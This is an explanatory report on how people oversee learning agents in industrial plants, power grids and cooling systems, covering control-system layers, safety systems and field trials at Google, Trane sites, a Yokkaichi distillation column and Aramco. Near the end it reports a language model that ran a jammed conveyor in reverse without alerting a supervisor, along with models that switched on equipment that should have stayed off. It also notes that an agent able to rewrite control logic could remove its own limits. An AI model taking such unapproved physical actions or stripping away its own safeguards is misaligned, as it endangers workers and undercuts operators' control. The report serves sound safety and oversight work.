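# Overseeing learning agents in power grids, industrial plants and sensor networks

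## Industrial control systems and where a learning agent fits

Operational technology (OT) refers to programmable devices and systems that monitor or change physical processes. An industrial control system is the part of OT that runs a plant or a grid. It consists of sensors, controllers, the networks between them and the screens that operators watch. These systems maintain the pressure in gas pipelines, match the output of power stations to demand, dose drinking water with chlorine and keep refineries within their operating limits. Most of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read.

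Learning agents have begun to take over some of the work of industrial control. A learning agent is software that chooses actions based on its training on data, whether or not it keeps learning after installation. One agent may suggest a temperature to an operator, while another sets it directly. To oversee an agent, the people responsible for a plant have to know what it can change, test it before they rely on it, notice when it goes wrong, and keep a safeguard that still works if nobody notices.

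*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that chemical and biological plants have used statistical techniques extensively, while reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choice of actions by trial and reward, had reached only niche applications. The paper found machine learning best established in soft sensors, which are models that estimate something a plant cannot easily measure, such as product quality, from things it can, such as temperatures and flows. A soft sensor does not choose actions, but if a controller takes its estimate as a measurement, an error in the model moves a valve just as a broken thermometer would.

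### One temperature, from sensor to screen

Take a reactor in which two chemicals combine and give off heat. The operators want it at 80 °C, and a jacket of cooling water around the vessel carries the surplus heat away. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the parts of such an arrangement in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, whose third revision dates from 2023. (Work on a fourth began in January 2026, and NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning.)

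A sensor measures the temperature and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with the set point, the target value of 80 °C, and calculates how far the cooling valve should open. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. In other systems the actuator might be a motor, a switch or a circuit breaker. When the valve opens further, more cold water flows and the temperature falls. The sensor then sends a new value and the calculation repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next calculation. In an open loop the valve would keep a fixed setting regardless of the temperature, and in manual mode a person would control it.

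The calculation itself is usually short. In the common form known as proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, if *e* is the measured temperature minus the set point, the valve opening *u* is:

u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt + K_d · de/dt

K_p weights the present error, K_i the accumulated error, and K_d the error's rate of change. An engineer tunes these three numbers and a colleague can check them, whereas a neural network doing the same job may have many thousands of parameters, and a reviewer can learn very little from any one of them.

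A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, often does this work, along with timing, counting and simple logic. Loops can nest, so the temperature loop may calculate a set point for the flow of cooling water while a faster loop holds the flow at that set point. NIST gives cycle times of milliseconds to minutes.

On a single site such as a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the control loops. A supervisory controller sends set points to the local controllers and collects their data. Because the local controllers divide the work, one fault does less damage. The operator uses a screen, the human-machine interface, to see the temperature now and over the past hours and to change the set point. A database called a historian stores the readings, which can later serve as training data.

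Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems run equipment spread over a wide area, such as power networks, pipelines and water distribution, from a control centre. At each distant site, a remote terminal unit (RTU) or a PLC controls the local equipment, and a central server collects data from it at intervals, for which NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. Some field devices, such as the protective relays that disconnect a faulty line, can act on their own programming without waiting for the control centre. An agent in a grid control room may therefore be using readings several seconds old, and relays can alter the grid between readings.

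### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy from field devices at level 0 to the corporate network at level 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity authorities of six other countries. Some of the AI uses in the table are established, and others are only possible. The reactor column is an illustration.

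| Level | Typical equipment | In the reactor example | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Thermometer, cooling valve | Source of training data and of readings that show deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | The PLC that calculates the valve opening | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
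| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, systems that manage production | The archive of temperatures | Predictions of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Orders and production planning | Better workflows, including with language models and agents; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

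The levels also serve as boundaries. NIST advises firewall rules that prevent a device at level 4 from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. Some sites also install a unidirectional gateway, which passes data one way only. A model on the business network can then receive the reactor temperature but cannot send commands to the valve. An agent that controls equipment must either run at a lower level or have a new opening in the boundary, and an intruder could use the same opening.

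Nearly everything in CISA's list monitors or advises. But a program's level does not determine how much it may do. A model inside a PLC might only raise an alarm, while a program at level 3 could send new set points to every loop on the site.

### Functional safety and the safety instrumented system

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong. It covers a valve that must close when the pressure rises, for example, but not a thick vessel wall, which protects people without having to respond. CISA uses the word "safety" in this sense and distinguishes it from security, which concerns information and information systems. The two can conflict. A password prompt that delays an operator in an emergency may improve security but harm safety, and NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

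A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate system of sensors, logic and valves or switches. When a process crosses a limit, the SIS brings it to a safe state, in which it cannot cause the harm in question. On the reactor, the SIS might have its own thermometer, logic unit and feed valve, and close that valve at 110 °C whatever the ordinary controller is doing. NIST notes that an SIS is often independent of the ordinary control layer, called the basic process control system, so that a failure in that layer leaves the protection intact. Older SISs had no connection to the control system. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data, but the safety part must still meet the international standard IEC 61511, which also governs how reliable each safety function has to be.

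A safety instrumented system (SIS) is useful for overseeing a learning agent because it can work without anyone understanding the agent. But it responds to thresholds that engineers set in advance for events they have identified. Suppose an agent finds that it can save energy by running a reactor cooler than before. The chemicals react more slowly, unreacted material collects in the vessel, and the temperature looks harmless until the material reacts all at once. If nobody had identified that hazard, the SIS may have no suitable threshold for it, or one that is reached too late.

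### Four degrees of authority

CISA sorts AI systems into three groups: passive systems that make recommendations, active systems that directly influence control, and systems that update the control logic. The active group is worth splitting in two, because changing a target value requires different safeguards from driving a valve.

An agent that only advises might tell the operator that a setting of 78 °C would save energy tonight, and the operator then enters that figure or ignores it. CISA gives the example of a maintenance predictor with read-only access to plant data. *The year of AI agents*, an article from the trade fair Hannover Messe, mentions agents that help to write code, analyse errors and suggest better machine settings. Engineers can test an advisory agent on past records by comparing its recommendations with what happened, and they can pass its recommendations through the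 plant's existing change procedure.

The next step is to let the agent change set points within bounds. It writes 78 °C into the controller without asking, and a separate check rejects anything outside, say, 75 to 85 °C. The PID controller still holds the temperature. Old records are no longer enough to test the agent, because its choices alter the readings it receives next, and the records show only what followed from the operators' choices. The engineers need a simulator, and later a cautious trial on the plant. They also have to consider combinations, since values that are safe one at a time may not be safe together. Ten set points with five permitted values each give 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, without counting the different orders in which the agent could change them. NIST's list of accidental threats includes an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a set point. A bound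 stops that mistake, whether a person or an agent makes it, but doesn't stop a wrong value inside the range.

An agent that acts on equipment directly sets the valve opening itself, with no simple controller between a bad output and the cooling water. It must produce an output within every control cycle, so tests must cover its slowest response as well as its typical one, and what the valve does when no output arrives. CISA urges caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. This is workable for a set point that changes once an hour, but not for a valve that moves every half second.

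Rewriting control logic means changing the program in the PLC, which may include the alarm limits and the check that keeps the set point between 75 and 85 °C. An agent with this power can remove the restrictions that made its other powers acceptable, and each rewrite replaces the program that the engineers tested. NIST advises plants to leave the key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. An agent with standing permission to rewrite logic would need either the switch left out of "Run" all the time or a person to turn it for each change.

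An agent that drafts a PLC program for an engineer to review is still an adviser, with much less power than an agent that can install the program. Product announcements can blur this distinction. Siemens (2025), a vendor, said its industrial agents "proactively execute entire processes without human intervention", but "process" could as easily mean an engineering task as a physical process. A buyer would still have to ask what the product can write to.

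### Three kinds of learning

Approval depends on whether an agent will change over time, as well as on what it is allowed to do. CISA warns about drift, a model's loss of accuracy as the process or its data move away from what it was trained on, and asks operators to update and validate their models. The division into frozen, retrained and continuously learning models follows from how plants approve changes and does not come from CISA.

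A frozen model stops changing when its training ends, so engineers can give it a version number, test that version and restore it from a backup. It may still give different outputs for the same input, since CISA points out that developers usually build some randomness into language models. But the plant keeps changing. Deposits build up in the cooling jacket, a supplier alters a raw material, or someone replaces a sensor. Lawrence and colleagues caution that a data-driven model may not be valid far beyond the conditions of its training, whereas a model built from physics and chemistry may extrapolate better. If a learned model corrects the output of a physical one, the combination may do no better than the physical model alone once conditions differ drastically from the training data. Whoever approves a frozen model should therefore also write down the conditions under which it is valid,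 and someone has to check that the plant is still within them.

Periodic retraining counters drift, but it means approving the agent many times instead of once. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to security changes, describes the usual process for making a change in a plant. Engineers review whether the change is feasible, and safety reviewers examine its effect on the safety systems. Other reviews cover the physical limits of the equipment, the disruption to production and the long-term maintenance burden. Management then authorises the change, and staff take a full backup immediately before and after making it. CISA adds that this process is almost always slower than patching in ordinary IT.

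A retrained model is a change to the plant in the guide's sense, although the guide is not about learned models. If the plant retrains its model every month and each review takes six weeks, a newer version will always exist before the review ends. Reviewers could save time by running each new version against a fixed set of test cases, but cases from before the plant changed cannot show whether retraining has corrected the drift. The training data may also narrow, because once an agent has run the reactor for a year, most of the new records come from the temperature range the agent chose. The next version may then perform better inside that range and worse outside it.

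An agent that learns while running keeps changing, so reviewers cannot approve a final version. They can approve the learning rule and the limits around it, but a test covers only the agent as it was when tested. If the agent learns by trial, it must sometimes take actions whose results it cannot predict well, and on a working reactor those actions affect real temperatures. Sensor faults can also have longer-lasting effects. A frozen model should recover once someone repairs the sensor, but a model that kept learning may have adjusted to the false readings. To undo that adjustment, staff need regular copies of the learned state and a log that shows when the readings went bad.

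Neither scale replaces the other. A plant might reasonably accept a continuously learning adviser sooner than a frozen model that drives valves.

### Constraints of older equipment

A learning agent is usually added to an existing plant. NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary IT, and CISA describes equipment in the 2026 guide that stays in use for decades. The agent and the computer it runs on may be replaced several times while the PLC stays the same. Some controllers have too little memory or computing power for any addition, so the agent has to run on a separate machine, and the plant then depends on one more network link. Some operating systems no longer receive patches. In some cases only one vendor can service the system, and an owner who installs third-party software without that vendor's approval can lose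 support.

There are few chances to install or test anything. Many processes run without a break, so owners plan outages days or weeks ahead, and a restart, the usual fix in an office, may halt production. NIST warns against testing security changes on live systems. CISA allows further tests of an AI system in production, but only after sufficient testing elsewhere. Most testing therefore has to happen on simulators and test rigs, and a faithful simulator may be hard to build for a forty-year-old plant with incomplete drawings.

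Many OT systems cannot tolerate late or irregularly timed responses, though they can often manage with modest volumes of data. A model that usually responds in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds would be suitable for hourly advice but too unreliable for a control loop that repeats every 100 milliseconds. Hosting the model in the cloud adds a network delay that the plant does not control.

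Many industrial protocols, the message formats in which these devices exchange readings and commands, have no authentication, so the receiving device cannot check who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quotes CISA's observation from February 2026 that secure versions have existed for over two decades. CISA interviewed owners and operators about why so few use them. The obstacles were cost, complexity and operational risk, not a lack of technical solutions, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a summary for the water sector. Without authentication, a learning agent has no sure way to distinguish a genuine temperature reading from a forged one, and the PLC has no way to distinguish the agent's commands from anyone else's. A limit inside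 the agent's software does not bind other senders on the same network, so the PLC, or something beyond it, has to enforce the limit.

Old plants have some features that make a learning agent easier to oversee. NIST observes that traffic on OT networks is more repeatable and predictable than office traffic, which should make an unusual command easier to spot. It also recommends designing systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. A plant with a working manual mode and staff who are practiced in using it can switch off an agent and keep running.

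Missing and inconsistent data are harder to work around. CISA says that proprietary formats, outdated systems and many different suppliers make it hard to assemble good training data, and older devices often keep minimal logs. It also mentions the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases, which new equipment alone will not solve. A well-run reactor spends years close to 80 °C and perhaps a few hours near its limit, so an agent trained on its records has little evidence about the conditions in which a mistake would do the most harm.

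## Learning controllers already running plants and cooling systems

Google announced in 2018 that a learning agent was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, and a Japanese chemical company let one move the valves of a distillation column in 2022. Both agents work with numbers, such as temperatures and valve positions, unlike the language-model agents now in trials for grid control rooms and network defence. The makers of the cooling and distillation agents have described what the agents could change, who could stop them and what took over when they were stopped. Most of the performance figures also come from the makers or their customers.

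### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But the operators also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for the same savings without the manual work. The next version, which had been running for some months when Google announced it in August 2018, therefore sends its actions straight to the cooling plant, with no human in the loop. Anyone planning to rely on human approval at a plant should first estimate how much work that approval will take.

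Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The agent discards actions whose results it cannot predict with confidence and those that break the operators' safety limits. It then selects the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's control system checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

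This second check can catch a bad command even if the cloud software has a bug, but it can miss a hazard that people overlooked when writing both lists. Google also restricted the agent's operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Operators can override the agent's commands and can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rule-based control. If the agent breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and does so gradually to avoid disturbing the cooling. These safeguards are all part of the control system, and Gamble and Gao do not describe a separate safety instrumented system of the kind a chemical plant has.

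The article reports that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the data centres' past performance when direct control launched, and around 30% better nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and the article attributes the improvement to the extra data. This implies that Google retrained the agent while it was in service, though the article does not say how often or who approved each version. Because the baseline is past performance, changes in equipment or server load could account for part of the gain. The figures date from August 2018, when the agent had been in control for only months.

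One data centre operator was surprised that the agent had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal. The discovery was welcome there, but engineers would want to review such a change in a chemical reactor before an agent made it, because running a reactor colder can be dangerous.

### Live trials on two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related agent in much more detail. A team from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, ran the agent at two sites: a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, in which refrigeration machines called chillers cool water, pumps circulate it, and towers release the heat outdoors.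 A rule-based controller from Trane had previously decided which machines ran and at what set points.

At one of the sites, the agent's actions had twelve parts. They included chilled-water temperatures between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), the flow of water through the pumps, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. The agent therefore changed set points and also switched equipment on and off. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

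1. It generates up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings, all of which comply with 59 fixed rules about permitted actions.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use that would follow from each combination over the next 15 minutes. They also predict 24 measurements that have limits, such as water temperatures. The networks have the same structure but different random starting points, so the spread of their predictions, σ, gives a measure of uncertainty around the average, μ.
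3. The agent removes a combination if μ + σ for any measurement exceeds its upper limit. (For a lower limit the test works the other way round.)
4. In 95% of cases it picks the combination with the lowest μ + σ for energy. In the other 5% it explores, choosing at random but favouring combinations with a low μ − σ.

The last step normally penalised actions with uncertain results, but favoured them during exploration because the agent learned most from trying them. Exploring on 5% of its 288 daily decisions meant about 14 experiments on a working cooling plant each day the agent was in charge. These experiments had to pass the same filters as any other action. The team also retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far.

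This agent learned from stored data, some of which it gathered through live exploration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe it as trained offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to forecast the results of its options. Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning and say its core is similar to the data-centre algorithm. The label makes little difference for oversight because the action depends on a trained model's predictions either way.

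#### Why old records were a poor test

The team had no accurate simulator and began with less than a year of records from Trane's controller. That controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings rarely changed. Networks trained on the records had low error by the usual measure because they could predict energy use from the weather and the building's load. Their predictions barely depended on the settings, so an agent could not use these networks to choose settings.

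The engineers found the fault by changing one input at a time. They might raise a chiller's set point by half a degree and compare the predicted change in energy use with what cooling experts and past data led them to expect. They assembled a few dozen such relationships and used the average error across them as the main criterion for deploying a new model. They also stopped training on the old controller's data and used only data from periods when the agent was in control, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

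The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers should run and left the remaining settings to the networks. They did this because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

#### Writing down the limits

The agent could always obey the 59 rules about actions, because they applied to its own commands. The 24 limits on measurements were harder to meet, since a water temperature also depends on the weather and how people use the building. According to Luo and colleagues, the agent stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did.

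Building managers could recognise a violation, but they had never had to write out every limit in advance. Some of the limits they supplied conflicted, so at times no action was permitted. Others forbade things that Trane's controller was already doing. The team worked with Trane to relax limits that were too tight. This process is more likely to correct tight limits than to add missing ones, although the paper does not discuss this. A limit that is too tight is soon noticed because it reduces savings or leaves no permitted action, whereas a missing limit may go unnoticed until something breaks.

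A limit also depends on the sensor that measures it. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the master thermometer on the shared supply pipe. The upper limit of 45 °F applied to the master reading, so the agent set the chiller to 47 °F to bring that reading to 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. But if the master thermometer was the inaccurate one, the water was 2 °F too warm, and the check on the limit would not have revealed it. Two degrees matter little in air conditioning, but the same behaviour would matter more in a process with a narrow safety margin, which is a reason to give the safety system its own sensors.

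#### Switching the agent off

Trane's controller remained the default, and the agent's commands had no effect until an operator of the building management system turned a switch. Control returned automatically to Trane's controller if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each disable the agent if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, but only Trane could then turn it back on. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment.

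Each trial lasted three months. The agent and Trane's controller alternated daily so that both faced similar weather and demand. The analysts left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Alternating the controllers provides stronger evidence than a comparison with past years. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger relative to an average plant.

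The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the machines ran near capacity and the agent had fewer choices. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so they do not show what the agent would save over a full year. The team also made many changes to the basic algorithm and did not have time to measure which ones helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the results as two field experiments rather than proof of a broad, lasting deployment.

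### Two valves on a butadiene column

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The column separates liquids by their boiling points, which are close together here, so it needs a steady liquid level and a well-judged supply of heat. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as they could. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

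The plant had already tried to automate this job with PID control and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to adjust the set points of PID loops. Neither could do it. The learning agent therefore replaced manual work, and it set the valves directly instead of giving a target to a simpler controller. The control-system company Yokogawa had developed the agent's algorithm, called FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials. (A separate AI system at the Kawasaki refinery, which ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes, is a joint project with Preferred Networks.)

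#### Eighteen months of preparation

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa (2022) says that engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the agent on it. They then tested the agent on live data and on past operating data, checking what it would have done when problems occurred. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. The team went back to training if the agent's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

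For the next six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,000 decisions. Google's operators had found this kind of work too laborious to continue indefinitely, but at Yokkaichi it was temporary, and the operators had already been making the adjustments by hand.

The agent took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran the valves for 35 days. Yokogawa says that people had to do little more than monitor it and that all the product met the required standards. Control Global reports that no operator took over manually in that time.

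#### Limits, and the decision to stop

Fixed rules limited what the agent could do. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. The emergency shutdown and fire protection systems also stayed in place. Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Safety standards require similar protection for ordinary controllers, so the plant did not have to invent a new kind for this one.

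Operators could stop the agent and return to conventional operation, but some apparently felt that they needed permission. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the production team, one member recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Waiting for permission is risky if the person they call doesn't answer. A plant can reduce this risk by stating in advance that any operator may stop the agent without justifying it first.

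The fallback at Yokkaichi also differed from the one in the cooling systems, where a rule-based controller took over when Google's agent or the agent in the building trials stopped. No automatic controller had ever managed these two valves at Yokkaichi, so returning to conventional operation means adjusting them by hand. After several years of the agent controlling them, some operators may have had little practice. The published accounts do not discuss this, but the plant could schedule periods of manual control to maintain the skill.

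#### Whether it learned on the job

The accounts describe an agent that learns on a simulator and then runs as a fixed model until engineers replace it. Yokogawa used data on the first version's behaviour to prepare a new version, which began work in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. The production team was later building another model and said it could return to the current one if the new one failed. This arrangement is much easier to oversee than daily retraining with live experiments.

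Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the interview, however, a new version started after such a shutdown. These accounts can both be true if the old model would still have worked but the engineers chose to improve it, or if they refer to different shutdowns. Keeping the same model would be strong evidence of robustness only if it ran unchanged in the modified plant for some time. Yokogawa (2023) also does not say how large the modifications were.

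#### Adoption and the strength of the record

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the agent in March 2023, after nearly a year of further operation. Yokogawa reports that control remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% applies only to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not measure savings in the whole plant's energy use. At the 2026 conference, Sakura said the agent had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

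That is a long record for an agent of this kind, but it provides only limited evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a period T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. At 95% confidence, a failure-free run of 35 days therefore rules out only average rates higher than one failure in about 12 days, and four failure-free years rule out only rates higher than one in about 16 months. The evidence for any single version of the model is weaker still, because the four years cover more than one version. Such a record may be enough for a controller that has other protections, but it would not justify removing them.

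All these results come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which both have an interest in the project's success. A Japanese government subsidy for industrial safety also supported the trial.

### Several agents at a gas plant, and a standard product

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents, based on the same FKDPP algorithm, directly control the removal of acid gases. A liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas, and heat from steam then drives the gases out so the liquid can be reused. Hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous, so a serious failure here could do far more harm than one that overheats a shopping centre.

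Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The agents work through Yokogawa's CENTUM VP control system, so the plant's existing safety functions still apply. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. However, a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement, which gives neither the baseline nor the measurement period.

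The announcement also reports a significant decrease in manual intervention. Operators can evidently still step in, but the announcement does not explain how they would take over from one agent while the others keep running. That situation deserves its own test, because agents that have trained together may depend on one another's behaviour, and replacing one with a person puts the rest in conditions they may not have met on the simulator. The announcement also does not say what limits each agent has or whether any of them learns in service.

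Yokogawa has since made this kind of control a standard part of its CENTUM product. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the learned model runs as a block inside the controller that executes the plant's ordinary control loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. AI agents wrote that article, and the outlet published it without prior human review.

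This removes the network link between the agent and the controller, which is one thing that can fail. But if the ordinary control loops run on the same device, a fault there could stop both the agent and its fallback. A buyer would need to check which functions share hardware and make sure that the emergency shutdown has its own.

The familiar display could also mislead engineers, because they can judge a learned block only by testing it, not by reading its parameters. Le Fil IA says the plant's operator evaluates the model before putting it into service. At Yokkaichi, two companies spent 18 months on one column, and Yokogawa's staff commented on the plant's data every day. A customer who buys the same function as a standard feature will have to decide how much of that work to repeat.

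## Trials of AI agents for plant recovery, grid control rooms and network defence

The cooling and distillation agents each do one job that engineers could describe in numbers beforehand. Recovery from a fault is harder to specify, because the people on shift may have to combine alarms, drawings and written procedures to work out what the plant can still do. Researchers have tried language models for this work. They have also used reinforcement learning to train agents to relieve overloaded power lines and respond to intruders on a plant's network. Nearly all of these trials took place in simulation or a laboratory.

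### Propose, simulate, validate

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, divide an operator's work among several pieces of software:

1. A monitoring agent compares sensor readings with their permitted ranges and starts the recovery when one falls outside.
2. An action agent, which is a language model, proposes a change.
3. A digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant, runs the proposal.
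4. A validation agent checks the simulated result against the plant's limits.
5. If the check fails, a reprompting agent rewrites the request to include the reason, and the action agent tries again.

When the language model runs out of attempts, the design hands control to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator. Neither of the two experiments tested this handover, which is the part of the design that matters most when the model fails. In one experiment, the software kept the last proposal after five retries, and in the other it applied the best action it had found.

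The first experiment represented the plant as a map of operating states and the permitted moves between them, and the model had to find a route from a faulty state to the normal one. The maps had 4 to 25 states and up to 300 moves. The abstract counts 180 maps, but the results cover 200, with 20 at each of ten sizes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, on average in under five seconds. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model running on local hardware, succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps. Retries often repeated the route that had just failed, although the prompt prohibited this. The experiment measured how well a language model can follow a complete map, but it didn't test whether a plant needs a language model for this task, since an ordinary search algorithm would solve every map.

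The second experiment used two small heaters on a laboratory bench, with a fan cooling one of them. The model had to hold their average temperature. GPT-3.5's average error was about a third larger than a PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large on a digital twin of them.

Delays were also a problem with the real heaters. The model took 34 seconds on average to choose an action, and 73 seconds at worst, while the heaters kept running on the previous command. The readings in the prompt went out of date, which caused more retries and longer delays. The team avoided this on the digital twin by pausing the simulated heaters while the model worked, but a real reactor can't be paused this way.

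The models sometimes handled physics poorly. In one example, a model gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. In another test, the temperature should have risen by about 0.5 °C between seconds 3 and 30, but the model predicted about 3.7 °C.

The validators in this experiment were also prompted language models, although the one for power limits called a checking tool. That validator's published prompt gives the upper limit as 30, without a unit, while the paper gives it as 0.3 W. The 30 may be a percentage, but a limit written in ordinary code would be unambiguous. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID control remains the best choice where timing requirements are strict, and suggest first using language models to give advice on non-critical matters.

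### Giving the model plant knowledge

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) changed the validator to rely mainly on fixed rules and gave their models facts from a knowledge graph, a database that records how a plant's equipment, operating states, faults and limits relate to one another. Software retrieves the facts relevant to the current fault and adds them to the prompt.

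The team tested this on two simulated plants. One is a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps, where the agent chooses the next operating state and switches equipment on or off. The other is a reactor with a cooling jacket, where three PID loops still control the process and the agent changes only their set points. The team ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

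| Simulated plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Degraded pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit | Clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Deposits that weaken cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Degraded pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

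The study's own totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, perhaps because they include ten runs without a fault. A failed reactor run did not necessarily leave the plant in danger, since runs in which the fallback took over also counted as failures.

GPT-4o-mini always activated the equipment that the mixing unit needed, but it also activated equipment that should have stayed off. With the degraded pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. With the faulty sensor, it chose a bypass route although the normal route still worked. Retries corrected occasional mistakes but not a persistent misunderstanding. When the cooling valve stuck, none of GPT-4o-mini's runs that needed a retry recovered.

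When there were deposits in the reactor, the temperature rose even with the cooling valve fully open. The successful proposals therefore reduced the feed of chemicals, which generated less heat but also lowered production.

Reactor runs took 43 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the model. Vyas and colleagues consider such delays acceptable for slow supervisory decisions but not for processes that need a response within milliseconds. Both models are old as of late 2026, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes. But the test left out a difficult part of the operator's job, because the monitoring software identified the fault for the agent. In a real control room, someone may first have to identify it during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can assess them.

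*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) brings together experiments at the University of Stuttgart, published from 2023 onwards. Some used a laboratory production line that people monitored throughout. The line successfully carried out 88% of the plans that language models made for 50 tasks. In another test, models had to choose the right command in 100 situations. GPT-4o was right in every routine case but in only 41% of cases involving unexpected events, such as missing parts or failed sensors.

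In one of the exceptions, a conveyor would not move forward. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor in reverse in case it was jammed. On a working line, this could have injured someone reaching into the machine.

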